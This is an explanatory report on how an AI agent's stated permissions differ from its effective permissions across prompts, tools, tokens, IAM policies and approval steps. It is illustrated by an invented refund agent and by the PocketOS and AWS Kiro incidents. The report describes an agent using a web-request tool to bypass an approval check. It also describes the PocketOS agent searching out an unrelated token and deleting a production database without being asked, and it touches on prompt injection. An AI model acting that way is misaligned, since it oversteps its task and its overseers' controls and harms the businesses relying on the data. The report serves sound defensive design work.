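# How organisations tie an AI agent's written permissions to its tools, credentials, identity and workflow rules

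## Where an agent's permissions are written and where they are enforced

An AI agent is a language model that can act on other systems, for example by querying a database, editing files, sending email or refunding a customer's order. Organisations usually describe an agent's job in a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user message. They often put the agent's limits there too, such as a $100 cap on refunds, a ban on touching the production database, and a requirement to ask before emailing a customer.

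An agent's prompt, including any limits written in it, goes only to the model. A payment service or database accepts or refuses a request based on the request itself and the credential that comes with it, whatever the prompt contains. An agent's permissions therefore exist in two versions, one in writing and one in software, and somebody has to keep them consistent. If a manager changes only the prompt, the agent still has the same access as before.

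### How a tool call works

A language model only produces output, so a developer who wants it to act has to supply tools: functions outside the model, such as a database query or a refund, that the model can request. Ordinary software around the model, the harness, supplies its context, runs the functions and returns the results. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models. A call goes like this:

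1. The harness sends the model the system prompt, the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which fixes the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance a refund tool with an order number and the amount 90.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the matching code. If the code has to call another service, it attaches a credential.
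4. The service checks the credential and accepts or refuses the request.
5. The harness puts the result, or the error, back into the conversation. The model then makes another request or writes its answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for OpenAI's models. One of its examples is a tool that issues refunds for lost orders.

The model receives a tool's schema and results but not its code, so it has no information about a limit in the code unless the tool's description mentions it. The descriptions are part of the prompt, because OpenAI's software inserts them into the system message. OpenAI also advises developers to explain in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to. These instructions help the model choose well, but they do not block calls.

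Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. Such a tool has usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the response. The customer can switch the tool on or off, but cannot use its own code to inspect each call before it runs.

Many tools now come ready-made. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with other systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under MCP, a server offers tools, and a client inside the harness requests the list and calls tools by name. The protocol's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, a growing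 share of which take actions.

### Where authority is set

An organisation can set an agent's authority in the prompt, the tool list, each tool's code, the credentials, the identity system's policies, and the workflow rules around the agent. A limit written in the prompt depends on the model following it. Software can enforce limits set in the other places, though in some of them, part of what looks like a control is also just text that the model has to follow.

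A rule in the prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the deterministic mechanisms on which computer security normally rests, such as the hardware setting that prevents a processor from running data as code. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a guard that refuses 99% of forbidden requests, which still lets 1% through. A good model may do far better on ordinary requests, but nobody can prove that it will always apply a policy correctly, and attackers can search for wordings on which it fails.

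A tool's description is text, but its presence on the tool list is a control if the harness or server rejects calls to unlisted tools. OpenAI's interface has a setting that restricts the model to a subset of its tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, a server can limit its list to the tools that the caller's credentials permit. Leaving a tool off a list is weaker than refusing to run it, and the specification separately requires servers to validate inputs and control access. It also instructs clients to distrust labels describing a tool's behaviour, such as "read-only", unless they come from a trusted server.

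Tool code can remove a decision from the model's control. When an application already knows which order a customer is asking about, OpenAI recommends that the developer leave the order number out of the refund tool's arguments and have the code fill it in. OpenAI suggests this to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents the model from using that tool to refund somebody else's order.

A token is a digital credential that a service accepts as proof of authority, and its scope states which operations or resources it covers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets and uses one. An MCP server refuses a client that has no token (web error code 401) and directs it to an authorization server, which issues a token, normally after the user consents in a browser. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it. If the scope is too narrow, the server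 should refuse with code 403 and name the scope that the operation needs, such as permission to write files. A client that acts for a user should then request a new token that covers both the earlier scopes and the added one.

A scope is a hard limit on any single call, but it can grow during a job, so it matters a good deal who approves the increase. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, warns that a user consents once and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own machine should skip the authorization exchange and take its credentials from the machine's environment, where other programs may also be able to read them.

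Identity and access management (IAM) systems sit behind the credentials, recording who or what each account represents and determining what it may access. Authentication establishes which account is making a request, and authorization determines whether that account may perform the requested action. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a given request. Under role-based access control (RBAC), administrators attach permissions to a role, such as "support staff", and every account with that role gets them. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses attributes of the requester, the resource and the situation. For example, a policy could allow a refund only when the order belongs to the customer in the conversation and the amount is below $100. Roles are simpler to manage but give less precise control. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28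 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator connect an MCP server once and gives employees access through their existing groups, so access depends on the employee's group rather than the task.

Workflow rules, mostly approvals, may be written in the prompt without being enforced. "Ask a manager before large refunds" is only an instruction if it appears in the prompt, but it becomes a control if the harness or the tool holds the call until a manager answers. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. Its July 2026 version lets a server stop partway through a call and request confirmation, after which the client repeats the call with the answer. The protocol's announcement quotes Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, as welcoming this for queries that would delete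 data. However, the server receives only the answer, so the check depends on the client putting the question to a person.

Logs record which authority an agent used, but they do not set that authority. A complete log helps people investigate a mistaken payment afterwards, but it does not stop the payment from being made.

### Stated and effective permissions

Let S be the agent's stated permissions: every action that the prompt and the organisation's other written rules allow. Let E be its effective permissions: every action that some reachable tool, paired with some reachable credential, can complete after the checks on that path. With T for the set of reachable tools and C for the set of reachable credentials,

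The actions an agent can take are those that at least one of its tools can send using one of its credentials, along a path where every check allows the action.

"Reachable" equipment includes anything the agent can use, even if the organisation didn't mean to provide it. A credential is reachable if the harness attaches it to the agent's calls, or if the agent can find it in a file and use it. An action is in E if the agent has even one open path to it, however well the organisation guards the others. An action that waits for a person's approval is outside E because the agent cannot complete it alone.

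This definition does not include the prompt. The prompt affects which actions the model attempts, and that may matter more than anything else in everyday use, but it does not change what would happen if the model attempted other actions.

Each set can contain actions that the other lacks. The excess, E minus S, contains actions that the agent can complete but no written rule allows. A token that allowed more than the written rule was a factor in the deletion at the software company PocketOS. The shortfall, S minus E, contains actions that the rules allow but the systems block. A shortfall is less dangerous than an excess, but it stops work, and the quickest way to end the resulting complaints is to give the agent a broader credential.

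The written permissions, S, are the harder set to define because sentences can be ambiguous. A prompt that allows refunds up to $100 may mean $100 per refund, per order or per customer. Its author may never have considered which, but software that enforces the limit has to apply one of them.

### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent. The agent's prompt allows refunds up to $100 and mentions no other kind of payment. Its refund tool can only make refunds, and the tool's code asks a manager to approve any above $500. The shop's key for the payment service permits both refunds and payouts (transfers from the shop's balance to a bank account) of any amount. The agent also has a web-request tool that can send any request to any address. The harness keeps the payment key in its environment, where the web-request tool can read it.

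A $90 refund is in both S and E. No control stops it, and none should.

The prompt's rule is the only control that prohibits a $300 refund. The tool doesn't require approval for refunds under $500, and the key has no limit.

The approval check works for a $900 refund as long as the agent uses the refund tool. But the agent can also use the web-request tool to send the same refund directly to the payment service with the same key, bypassing the check in the refund tool's code. The $900 refund is therefore in E as well.

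The agent has no dedicated tool for the payout, and the prompt doesn't prohibit or even mention the payout. But the key permits it, and the agent can send it with the web-request tool.

An agent has little reason to look for another way to issue a refund while its refund tool works, but a refusal may give it one. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass tool errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is sensible when the error is a wrongly formatted date, but riskier when the error is a refusal meant to enforce a permission.

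The shop could make several changes, and they do quite different things:

| Change | $90 refund | $300 refund | $900 refund | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Completes | Completes | Completes by web request | Completes by web request |
| Stricter wording in the prompt | Completes | Completes | Completes by web request | Completes by web request |
| Refund tool asks for approval above $100 | Completes | Completes by web request | Completes by web request | Completes by web request |
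| Key covers refunds only | Completes | Completes | Completes by web request | Payment service refuses |
| Only the refund tool can use the key | Completes | Completes | Needs approval | No route |
| Approval above $100, and only the refund tool can use the key | Completes | Needs approval | Needs approval | No route |

"Completes" here means that the systems would let the action through if the model tried it. Stricter wording makes the attempt less likely but doesn't change any entry. More surprisingly, the lower approval threshold doesn't change any entry either, except for the route that the $300 refund has to take. The lower threshold is still useful because an agent that simply misjudges an amount will probably use the refund tool and trigger the check, but it doesn't block the second route.

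Preventing the web-request tool from accessing the key closes that route. Removing the tool would also close it, provided that no other tool, such as a command line, can send requests with the key. However, the agent would lose whatever else it used the web for. In the last row of the table, E matches S for these four actions. Restricting the key to refunds as well would take little effort, and the restriction would still hold if the refund tool's code had a bug.

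If the payment service can cap the key at $100 per transaction, the cap will block the $300 and $900 refunds however the agent attempts them, even after a manager has approved them. Approved refunds above $100 therefore need a separate key. The capped key can still make small payouts unless the shop removes that permission too. Limiting the key to reading payment records would go too far and create a shortfall, because the prompt would still allow the $90 refund but the payment service would reject it.

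None of these changes limits the total refunded. In the original set-up, two refunds of $450 on one order need no approval because each is below the $500 threshold, and nine refunds of $100 would comply with the prompt's wording. To prevent this, the tool or the payment service has to keep a running total.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The ideas behind these repairs are much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to a well-meaning agent as much as to a hijacked one. Matching E to S does not satisfy the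 principle if the prompt's author granted more privileges than the job requires.

An agent's job is hard to know in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent that a developer tells to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the developer next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a US government concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions.

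The shop's approval check violates complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", because it covers only one of the two routes for large refunds. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. Consent that a user gave hundreds of calls ago may also be out of date. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a decision at each tool call instead of broad trust at the start. The Agentic AI Foundation advises organisations to enforce scope somewhere they control rather than rely on the agent to behave well. Its example is a set-up at the software-hosting company GitHub, where the MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions does the writes, and a gateway controls which tools an agent can see.

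The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how the operators gave a compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills. The compiler was running with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use when writing a file.

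A support agent is in much the same position. It carries out customers' requests with the company's key, and the payment service cannot determine who originated a request. Prompt injection makes this worse. It is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction, so the request may come from a stranger who has no account with the company. Surapani and colleagues class it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. Such text is difficult to filter out because agents have legitimate reasons to take instructions from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool's documentation, which has to influence the agent for it to use the tool.

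Hardy doubted that adding more checks to the compiler would help, since somebody would have to revise them whenever a new sensitive file appeared. A prompt that lists forbidden actions has the same problem. Hardy proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that identifies a thing and carries the authority to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not provide one for the billing file without already having it. Most agent tools pass plain names instead. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that an identifier such as a shopping-basket number is "a name, not a capability", and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's authority over it on every call.

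## The PocketOS deletion: a written rule and a token that allowed more

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, including their bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that those businesses depended on. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

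Most of the public evidence comes from PocketOS and Railway, which both have something to defend. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the company's side on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab replied on Railway's blog the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts print the same command for the request that deleted the data, but they disagree about whether Railway offered safer credentials and what happened to the backups.

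### From a staging task to a production database

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk space where a database on Railway keeps its files.

It needed a Railway token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway's API (the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions) a single web request containing the token, the operation volumeDelete and a volume's ID. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

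It is less clear how a staging task reached production. The agent later wrote that it had expected the deletion to affect only staging. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume in one environment. The agent's request gave only a volume ID. The agent may therefore have been working from staging when it deleted a volume that production also used, but neither account confirms this.

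The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. He spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway recovered the data by Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, making contact with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Leib's dates imply that the deletion happened on Saturday 25 April, but Crane's post, published that day, puts it on the previous afternoon.

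The 30 minutes don't include the time Crane spent waiting for Railway. He had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

### What the written rule covered

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted two of its instructions. One was a rule against guessing, written in capitals with an expletive. The other began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for commands the user explicitly requested. Git records the history of a project's code, and the rule's examples were commands that can overwrite that history or discard work. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and with PocketOS's own project rules.

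The git rule doesn't mention volumes, databases or Railway, but most people who had to ask before overwriting code history would infer that deleting a database also needs permission. The agent drew the same inference in its answer, but only after the deletion. Software that enforced the rule as written would have blocked a forced push but allowed the request to Railway. The rule against guessing is broad enough to cover the deletion, but no program can tell from a web request whether its sender was guessing.

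The deletion was outside the agent's stated permissions mainly because it was not part of its task. Nobody had written a corresponding limit on Railway operations, so PocketOS had no precise rule for a control to enforce.

Cursor, as the harness, could also have held the command for approval. By July 2026, Cursor documented several approval settings, including one that lets only listed actions run without approval and another, "Run Everything", that runs every tool call automatically. Crane doesn't say which setting PocketOS used in April. He complains that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, so he evidently expected the harness to intervene. If Cursor had asked a person to approve the request, they would at least have had the word volumeDelete on screen.

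### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane presents the agent's answer as a confession, and it reads like one. The agent lists its failings in the first person and ends by admitting that it had broken every principle it was given. Most of the press coverage quoted the answer.

But a language model explains its past actions the same way it writes anything else, by continuing the text it has been given. By the time Crane asked, that text would normally have included the rules, the deletion request and his question. A second copy of the model, given the same transcript, could have written much the same confession without having deleted anything. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, made a similar objection. One described the answer as words strung together in "trying to make a pleasing-sounding answer".

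Parts of the agent's answer can still be checked. PocketOS can compare the quoted rules with its configuration files, and the conversation will show whether anybody asked for a deletion. The agent said it had not opened Railway's documentation first, and a log of its tool calls would show whether that is true. Crane's post includes the command and the agent's answer but not the full log.

The claim that the agent "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging is harder to verify, because an ordinary log doesn't record what produced the action. A model that had never considered production could have written the same sentence afterwards. The answer also overstates the breach, since the git rule it cites didn't cover the command.

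This uncertainty affects only why the agent attempted the deletion. Both companies describe the token and the API in similar terms, so the reasons it succeeded are well documented.

### A token for domains that could delete a database

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, through Railway's command-line program. He writes that Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. It was an account token, the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab accepts that it had more access than the work required.

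They part ways over the alternatives. According to Crane, customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning that it had an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

| Credential | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace, which usually belongs to a team |
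| Project token | One environment of one project |
| OAuth (a browser login for outside applications) | Whatever the user agrees to share |

Crane was wrong about environments. The January 2026 version of Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that work in only one environment. A project token for staging could not have authorised a request to production.

His case was stronger on operations, because the three kinds of token differ in where they work, and none lets the customer choose what the holder may do there. PocketOS could not have created a token that only managed domains. If the domains belonged to its live service, as seems likely, the narrowest suitable token would have been a project token for production, the environment that held the data. Railway might still have refused that token's requests, since pascal, a Railway customer, had found some years earlier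 that project tokens were not authorised for certain queries even inside their own project. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether a project token could have deleted the volume or managed the domains.

Other hosts let customers limit which operations a token allows. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) describes tokens that Supabase released to all customers in October. The customer picks the projects a token covers and sets each capability, such as database or storage, to read or read-write. Supabase's MCP server checks these permissions at every tool call.

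Customers can also end up with a broad token because a narrow one failed. A few months before the deletion, jjao asked Railway's forum for help with a workspace token, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, and was told that the task needed an account token. jjao hadn't known that workspace tokens were a separate kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

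The token's location mattered as much as its scope. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That is a fair point about his intent, but a token that the agent can find and use adds to its effective permissions. A review of the credentials that PocketOS had deliberately assigned to the agent would have missed this one.

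### Two deletion paths and two kinds of backup

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard, Railway queued the deletion for 48 hours and emailed a link for restoring the volume. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, so the dashboard's safeguard didn't apply.

Railway's staff knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer whose database had two conflicting volumes used the same volumeDelete operation and removed the wrong one, which held production data. The customer asked for any surviving copy in a forum post, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour window and that the deletion was permanent.

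Crane complained that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. He cites a sentence that was in Railway's documentation in February 2026, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". This establishes that the backups went when the volume was wiped, but not where Railway physically stored them. Abdelwahab writes that the API's deletion cascaded to the backup records and made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. He adds that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up their own backups.

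The recovery proves that a copy survived somewhere, but Crane couldn't see it or restore it himself. For two days he was in about the same position as if he had no recent backup. Other customers can't count on the same recovery. The employee who answered antjanlaban didn't offer a disaster backup. Neither did the reply in *Production Data Loss* to muckenhammer-create (2026), a customer who had replaced a production volume in May, after Abdelwahab's post. That reply said that customers had to set up backups themselves and that, if the volume had been wiped instead of deleted, there was "no path forward".

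### What Railway changed

Railway's first fix was to give API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions. Had that delay been in place on 24 April, the agent could still have started the deletion, but Crane could have reversed it himself instead of waiting for Railway. Anyone with such a token therefore still has effective permission to delete a volume, but can no longer do so irreversibly with a single call.

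Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as one sent by text message or email. Several Hacker News commenters thought an ordinary confirmation step would be useless, because an agent trying to delete the volume would simply send the second request. A message to a person's phone avoids that problem but makes routine deletions impossible to automate. The delay works without the agent's cooperation and lets scripts keep working, which probably explains its appeal to a hosting company, but somebody has to notice the loss within two days.

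The delay also covers only the operations Railway has applied it to. The reply to muckenhammer-create excluded wiped volumes from the 48-hour window. A command that empties a database's tables doesn't delete the volume, so a delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect against that either.

Railway has been slow to tell API users about the delay. In August 2026 its API documentation still described volume deletion as permanent. That month a customer reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon) that the API had confirmed a deletion but the volume was still listed. The customer thought the deletion had failed and tried five times in all before learning that Railway was holding the volume for 48 hours. An agent that relies on the same message could make the same mistake.

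The second repair delays the deletion of backups too, so deleting a volume no longer deletes its backups immediately. This helps only customers who have set up backups. A copy with another provider would be safer, provided the agent can't also reach a credential for that provider.

Abdelwahab also promised to look again at how customers choose a token's scope. By August Railway had published sign-in instructions for AI agents that advise, "Choose the narrowest token that does the job". This is sensible advice, but it doesn't limit what a token can do. As of December, Railway's *Public API* lists the same three types of token as before, and a customer still gets the broadest one by selecting "No workspace", which sounds like the option with the least access.

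The clearest improvement came in November, when Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that a workspace's administrators can now see all of its tokens, with their creators and dates, and revoke any of them. Previously, only the person who created a workspace token could see or revoke it. The change makes forgotten workspace tokens much easier to find. The announcement doesn't cover account tokens, the kind the PocketOS agent used.

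By then Railway had already disclosed a security breach, on 21 October, in which an intruder might have read customers' stored passwords and keys. It responded by cancelling all API and project tokens created before the incident, according to Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, on the blog of a competing database company. A token left in a file since the spring would have stopped working that week, even though nobody had decided that it allowed too much.

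Railway also responded by steering agents towards its MCP server and away from the raw API. Abdelwahab describes a connection in which the user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share, and the agent receives short-lived tokens with nothing stored on disk. The access tokens expire within an hour, which limits how long a leaked copy can be used. He adds that the server has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

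That goes too far, because the PocketOS agent didn't use the MCP server, and a similar agent could still bypass it by sending a web request with a token from a file. The setup Abdelwahab describes is also no longer the default. As of December 2026, Railway's documentation recommends connecting through its command-line program, which reuses the login session saved on the user's machine. Only the browser route lets users choose workspaces and projects. The MCP server also doesn't accept project tokens, the narrowest of the three token types, because it needs a user's identity for billing and audit records. It labels destructive tools, but the client controls whether a person is asked before they run. The documentation advises customers to keep the server away from critical environments where possible.

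Cooper also pointed to Guardrails, a product that lets a workspace's administrators disable certain actions for other members. When Abdelwahab wrote, Guardrails had two policies, which limited how members could expose services to the public internet. Neither applied to volumes.

### Could a person or a script have done the same?

Many readers of Crane's post thought AI had little to do with the deletion, since anyone with that token could have deleted the database. They are right about the request itself. Abdelwahab says the API treated it exactly as it would have treated one from a deployment script. antjanlaban had already lost production data through the same operation while trying to repair a database, and antjanlaban's post doesn't mention an agent.

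The comparison is less convincing for the steps that came before the request. A script uses the credential its author gave it and normally stops with an error if that credential is wrong. When the Cursor agent hit a credential problem, it looked for another credential. A person could do that too, but an engineer who found a token in an unrelated file would probably wonder what it was for, and might well ask before using it to delete a disk. Abdelwahab claims more broadly that people stop and ask for help after a mistake while agents tend to carry on, but he gives no figures, and one incident can't show how often agents behave like this.

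Railway's delay limits the damage whoever makes the mistake, and so would a token that could only manage domains. Removing old tokens from readable files, or keeping credentials outside the agent's environment, matters more once an agent can search those files. Crane's token could delete volumes from the day he made it, but a script that only managed domains would never have used that power, however long the token stayed in its file.

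## The AWS Cost Explorer interruption: an agent working under an engineer's role

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had an interruption to Cost Explorer in one of its two regions in mainland China. Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending. The case involves Kiro, a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers.

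The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Amazon's employees say the company's AI tools had the permissions of whoever was running them, which is a more ordinary arrangement.

### Two accounts of the interruption

The Financial Times first reported the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but that the engineers involved hadn't needed it.

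In a rebuttal published on Friday 20 February, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said a misconfigured role caused the problem and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have done the same. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

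The two accounts agree that Cost Explorer was interrupted in one Chinese region, that an AI tool was involved (Amazon calls this a coincidence), and that an engineer had more access than intended. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration of its own. It doesn't mention the deletion, so that claim still rests on the newspaper's anonymous sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) also presents the deletion as an allegation.

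Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more sharply about a second event. Three employees told the newspaper that Amazon Q Developer, an older AWS coding assistant, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. That would make the company's statements consistent, but the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* later repeated that AWS had suffered at least two incidents.

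There is less evidence here than in the PocketOS case. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but has not published it, and neither side has released the agent's instructions, its commands or the role's policy. People outside the company know that the agent's effective permissions were broader than someone at Amazon expected, but not what its stated permissions were.

### Three separate controls

An AWS role is an identity with its own permissions, which a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS checks whether the role allows a request, regardless of whether a person or an agent decided to send it. A coding agent on an engineer's machine normally uses the credentials configured there, so it can do everything the engineer's role allows. In guidance from April 2026, AWS warns that developers often let agents use the developers' own administrator roles, or even production roles. Those roles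 are broad because their designers relied on human judgment as a safeguard.

The two-person rule is a separate control, and it works only if the role doesn't allow changes without a second person's approval. If a company's release system holds every change for a colleague's approval, but an engineer's role also allows deletion requests sent straight to the cloud service, anyone or any agent using that role can bypass the approval, just as the refund agent could bypass its manager's. A misconfigured role could explain why the engineers at AWS didn't need a second approval, though Amazon hasn't confirmed this explanation.

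Kiro's request for authorisation is a third control, built into the harness. The request goes to the person running the agent, whose role the agent is using, so even when the control works, it provides only one person's approval.

Kiro's default authorisation requests may also cover less than Amazon suggested when it said that Kiro asks "before taking any action". According to AWS's *Privacy and security* page in the Kiro documentation, as of August 2026, the default mode, Autopilot, applies file edits immediately and asks only before running shell commands or writing to certain protected files. The default may have been different in December 2025, but if it was similar, a deletion by shell command would have triggered a prompt unless someone had approved such commands in advance. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent fix the problem "without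 intervention", which suggests that nobody was reviewing each step.

Approving commands in advance can easily allow too much. According to the same documentation, Kiro compares only the beginning of a command with its list of trusted commands, so a harmless entry ending in a wildcard can also let through a second command chained to the first. AWS's *Permissions* describes a newer system that splits chained commands and checks each part. The newer system also lets a company's administrators impose refusals and prompts that a developer's own settings can't override.

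Kiro's other main mode, Supervised, asks the user to accept or reject file edits after each turn. AWS warns in a May 2026 copy of its *Privacy and security* that this is "a code review workflow, not a security control". Choosing this mode does not change the engineer's AWS role.

### How AWS permissions combine

AWS builds a role's permissions from several kinds of policy, which AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains. An identity policy grants actions to a user or role. A permission boundary sets the most that an identity policy can grant, but grants nothing itself. A session policy narrows one temporary session. An explicit deny in any of them overrides every permission to act. In the usual case,

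allowed actions = (identity policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy) − explicit denies

where ∩ means that an action has to appear in all of the sets. Organisations can add a further limit for whole accounts, a service control policy, which AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* treats as another set in the intersection.

In this invented example, an engineer's role allows all five actions in the table below. The engineer's team creates a separate role for an agent by copying the engineer's identity policy. A security administrator adds a boundary and an explicit deny on deletions to the new role. When the agent starts a job to fix a faulty setting, the launching software attaches a session policy for that job.

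| Action | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Explicit deny | Agent's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Allows | Allows | Allows | No | Succeeds |
| Update the environment | Allows | Allows | Allows | No | Succeeds |
| Delete the environment | Allows | Allows | Allows | Yes | Fails |
| Read customer records | Allows | Allows | Omits | No | Fails |
| Create a user account | Allows | Omits | Omits | No | Fails |

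The engineer can still do all five. If the administrator had attached the same boundary to the engineer's role, the engineer would also have lost the ability to create accounts, which is a good practical reason to give the agent its own role.

The permission to update still needs thought, because an update with the wrong settings could take the service down without deleting anything. As an exception to the formula, a policy attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, can grant access directly to a particular session in the same account, even if the boundary and session policy omit the action. An explicit deny still blocks that access, so for an action that an agent must never take, it is safer than leaving the action off the list of allowed actions.

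Session policies also require control over the software that obtains the agent's credentials. Developers who use a ready-made agent such as Kiro usually can't attach a session policy to each call, so AWS advises them to choose a narrow role beforehand and have their security team put a boundary on it. The narrow role helps only if the agent can't also reach a broader credential, and AWS warns that Kiro may have access to credentials stored in the user's environment.

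### AWS's guidance for agents

In its April guidance, AWS writes, "You must assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements". It therefore tells customers to choose permissions based on both what the job needs and how much damage the agent could do with them.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, with a recognisable name and tag, and an organisation-wide policy that stops agents from taking on human operators' roles. When an agent works for a user, its token should carry signed information about that user, so that the receiving service can check the user's rights without the agent holding the user's credentials. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* also recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, temporary grants for more powerful operations, and quarterly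 permission reviews.

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* arranges these practices into five maturity levels:

| Level | Typical arrangements |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Shared, long-lived keys; some roles serve both people and agents; broad permissions |
| 2. Emerging | A role for each agent; separate logs of agent activity; first attempts at least privilege |
| 3. Defined | Central management of agent identities; short-lived credentials with session policies; rules against agents taking human roles |
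| 4. Proactive | User information inside tokens; a boundary on every agent role; temporary grants that AWS revokes automatically |
| 5. Optimized | Continuous checks of permissions against actual use; automatic repairs; exercises that simulate attacks |

If the Financial Times' sources are right, Amazon's internal agents shared their operators' permissions in December 2025, as agents do at level 1. Nothing in either account suggests that Amazon's practice had the other features of level 1, such as long-lived keys. The levels are a vendor's advice, and levels 3 and 4 rely on AWS's own products. AWS offers no data on whether organisations at higher levels have fewer incidents.

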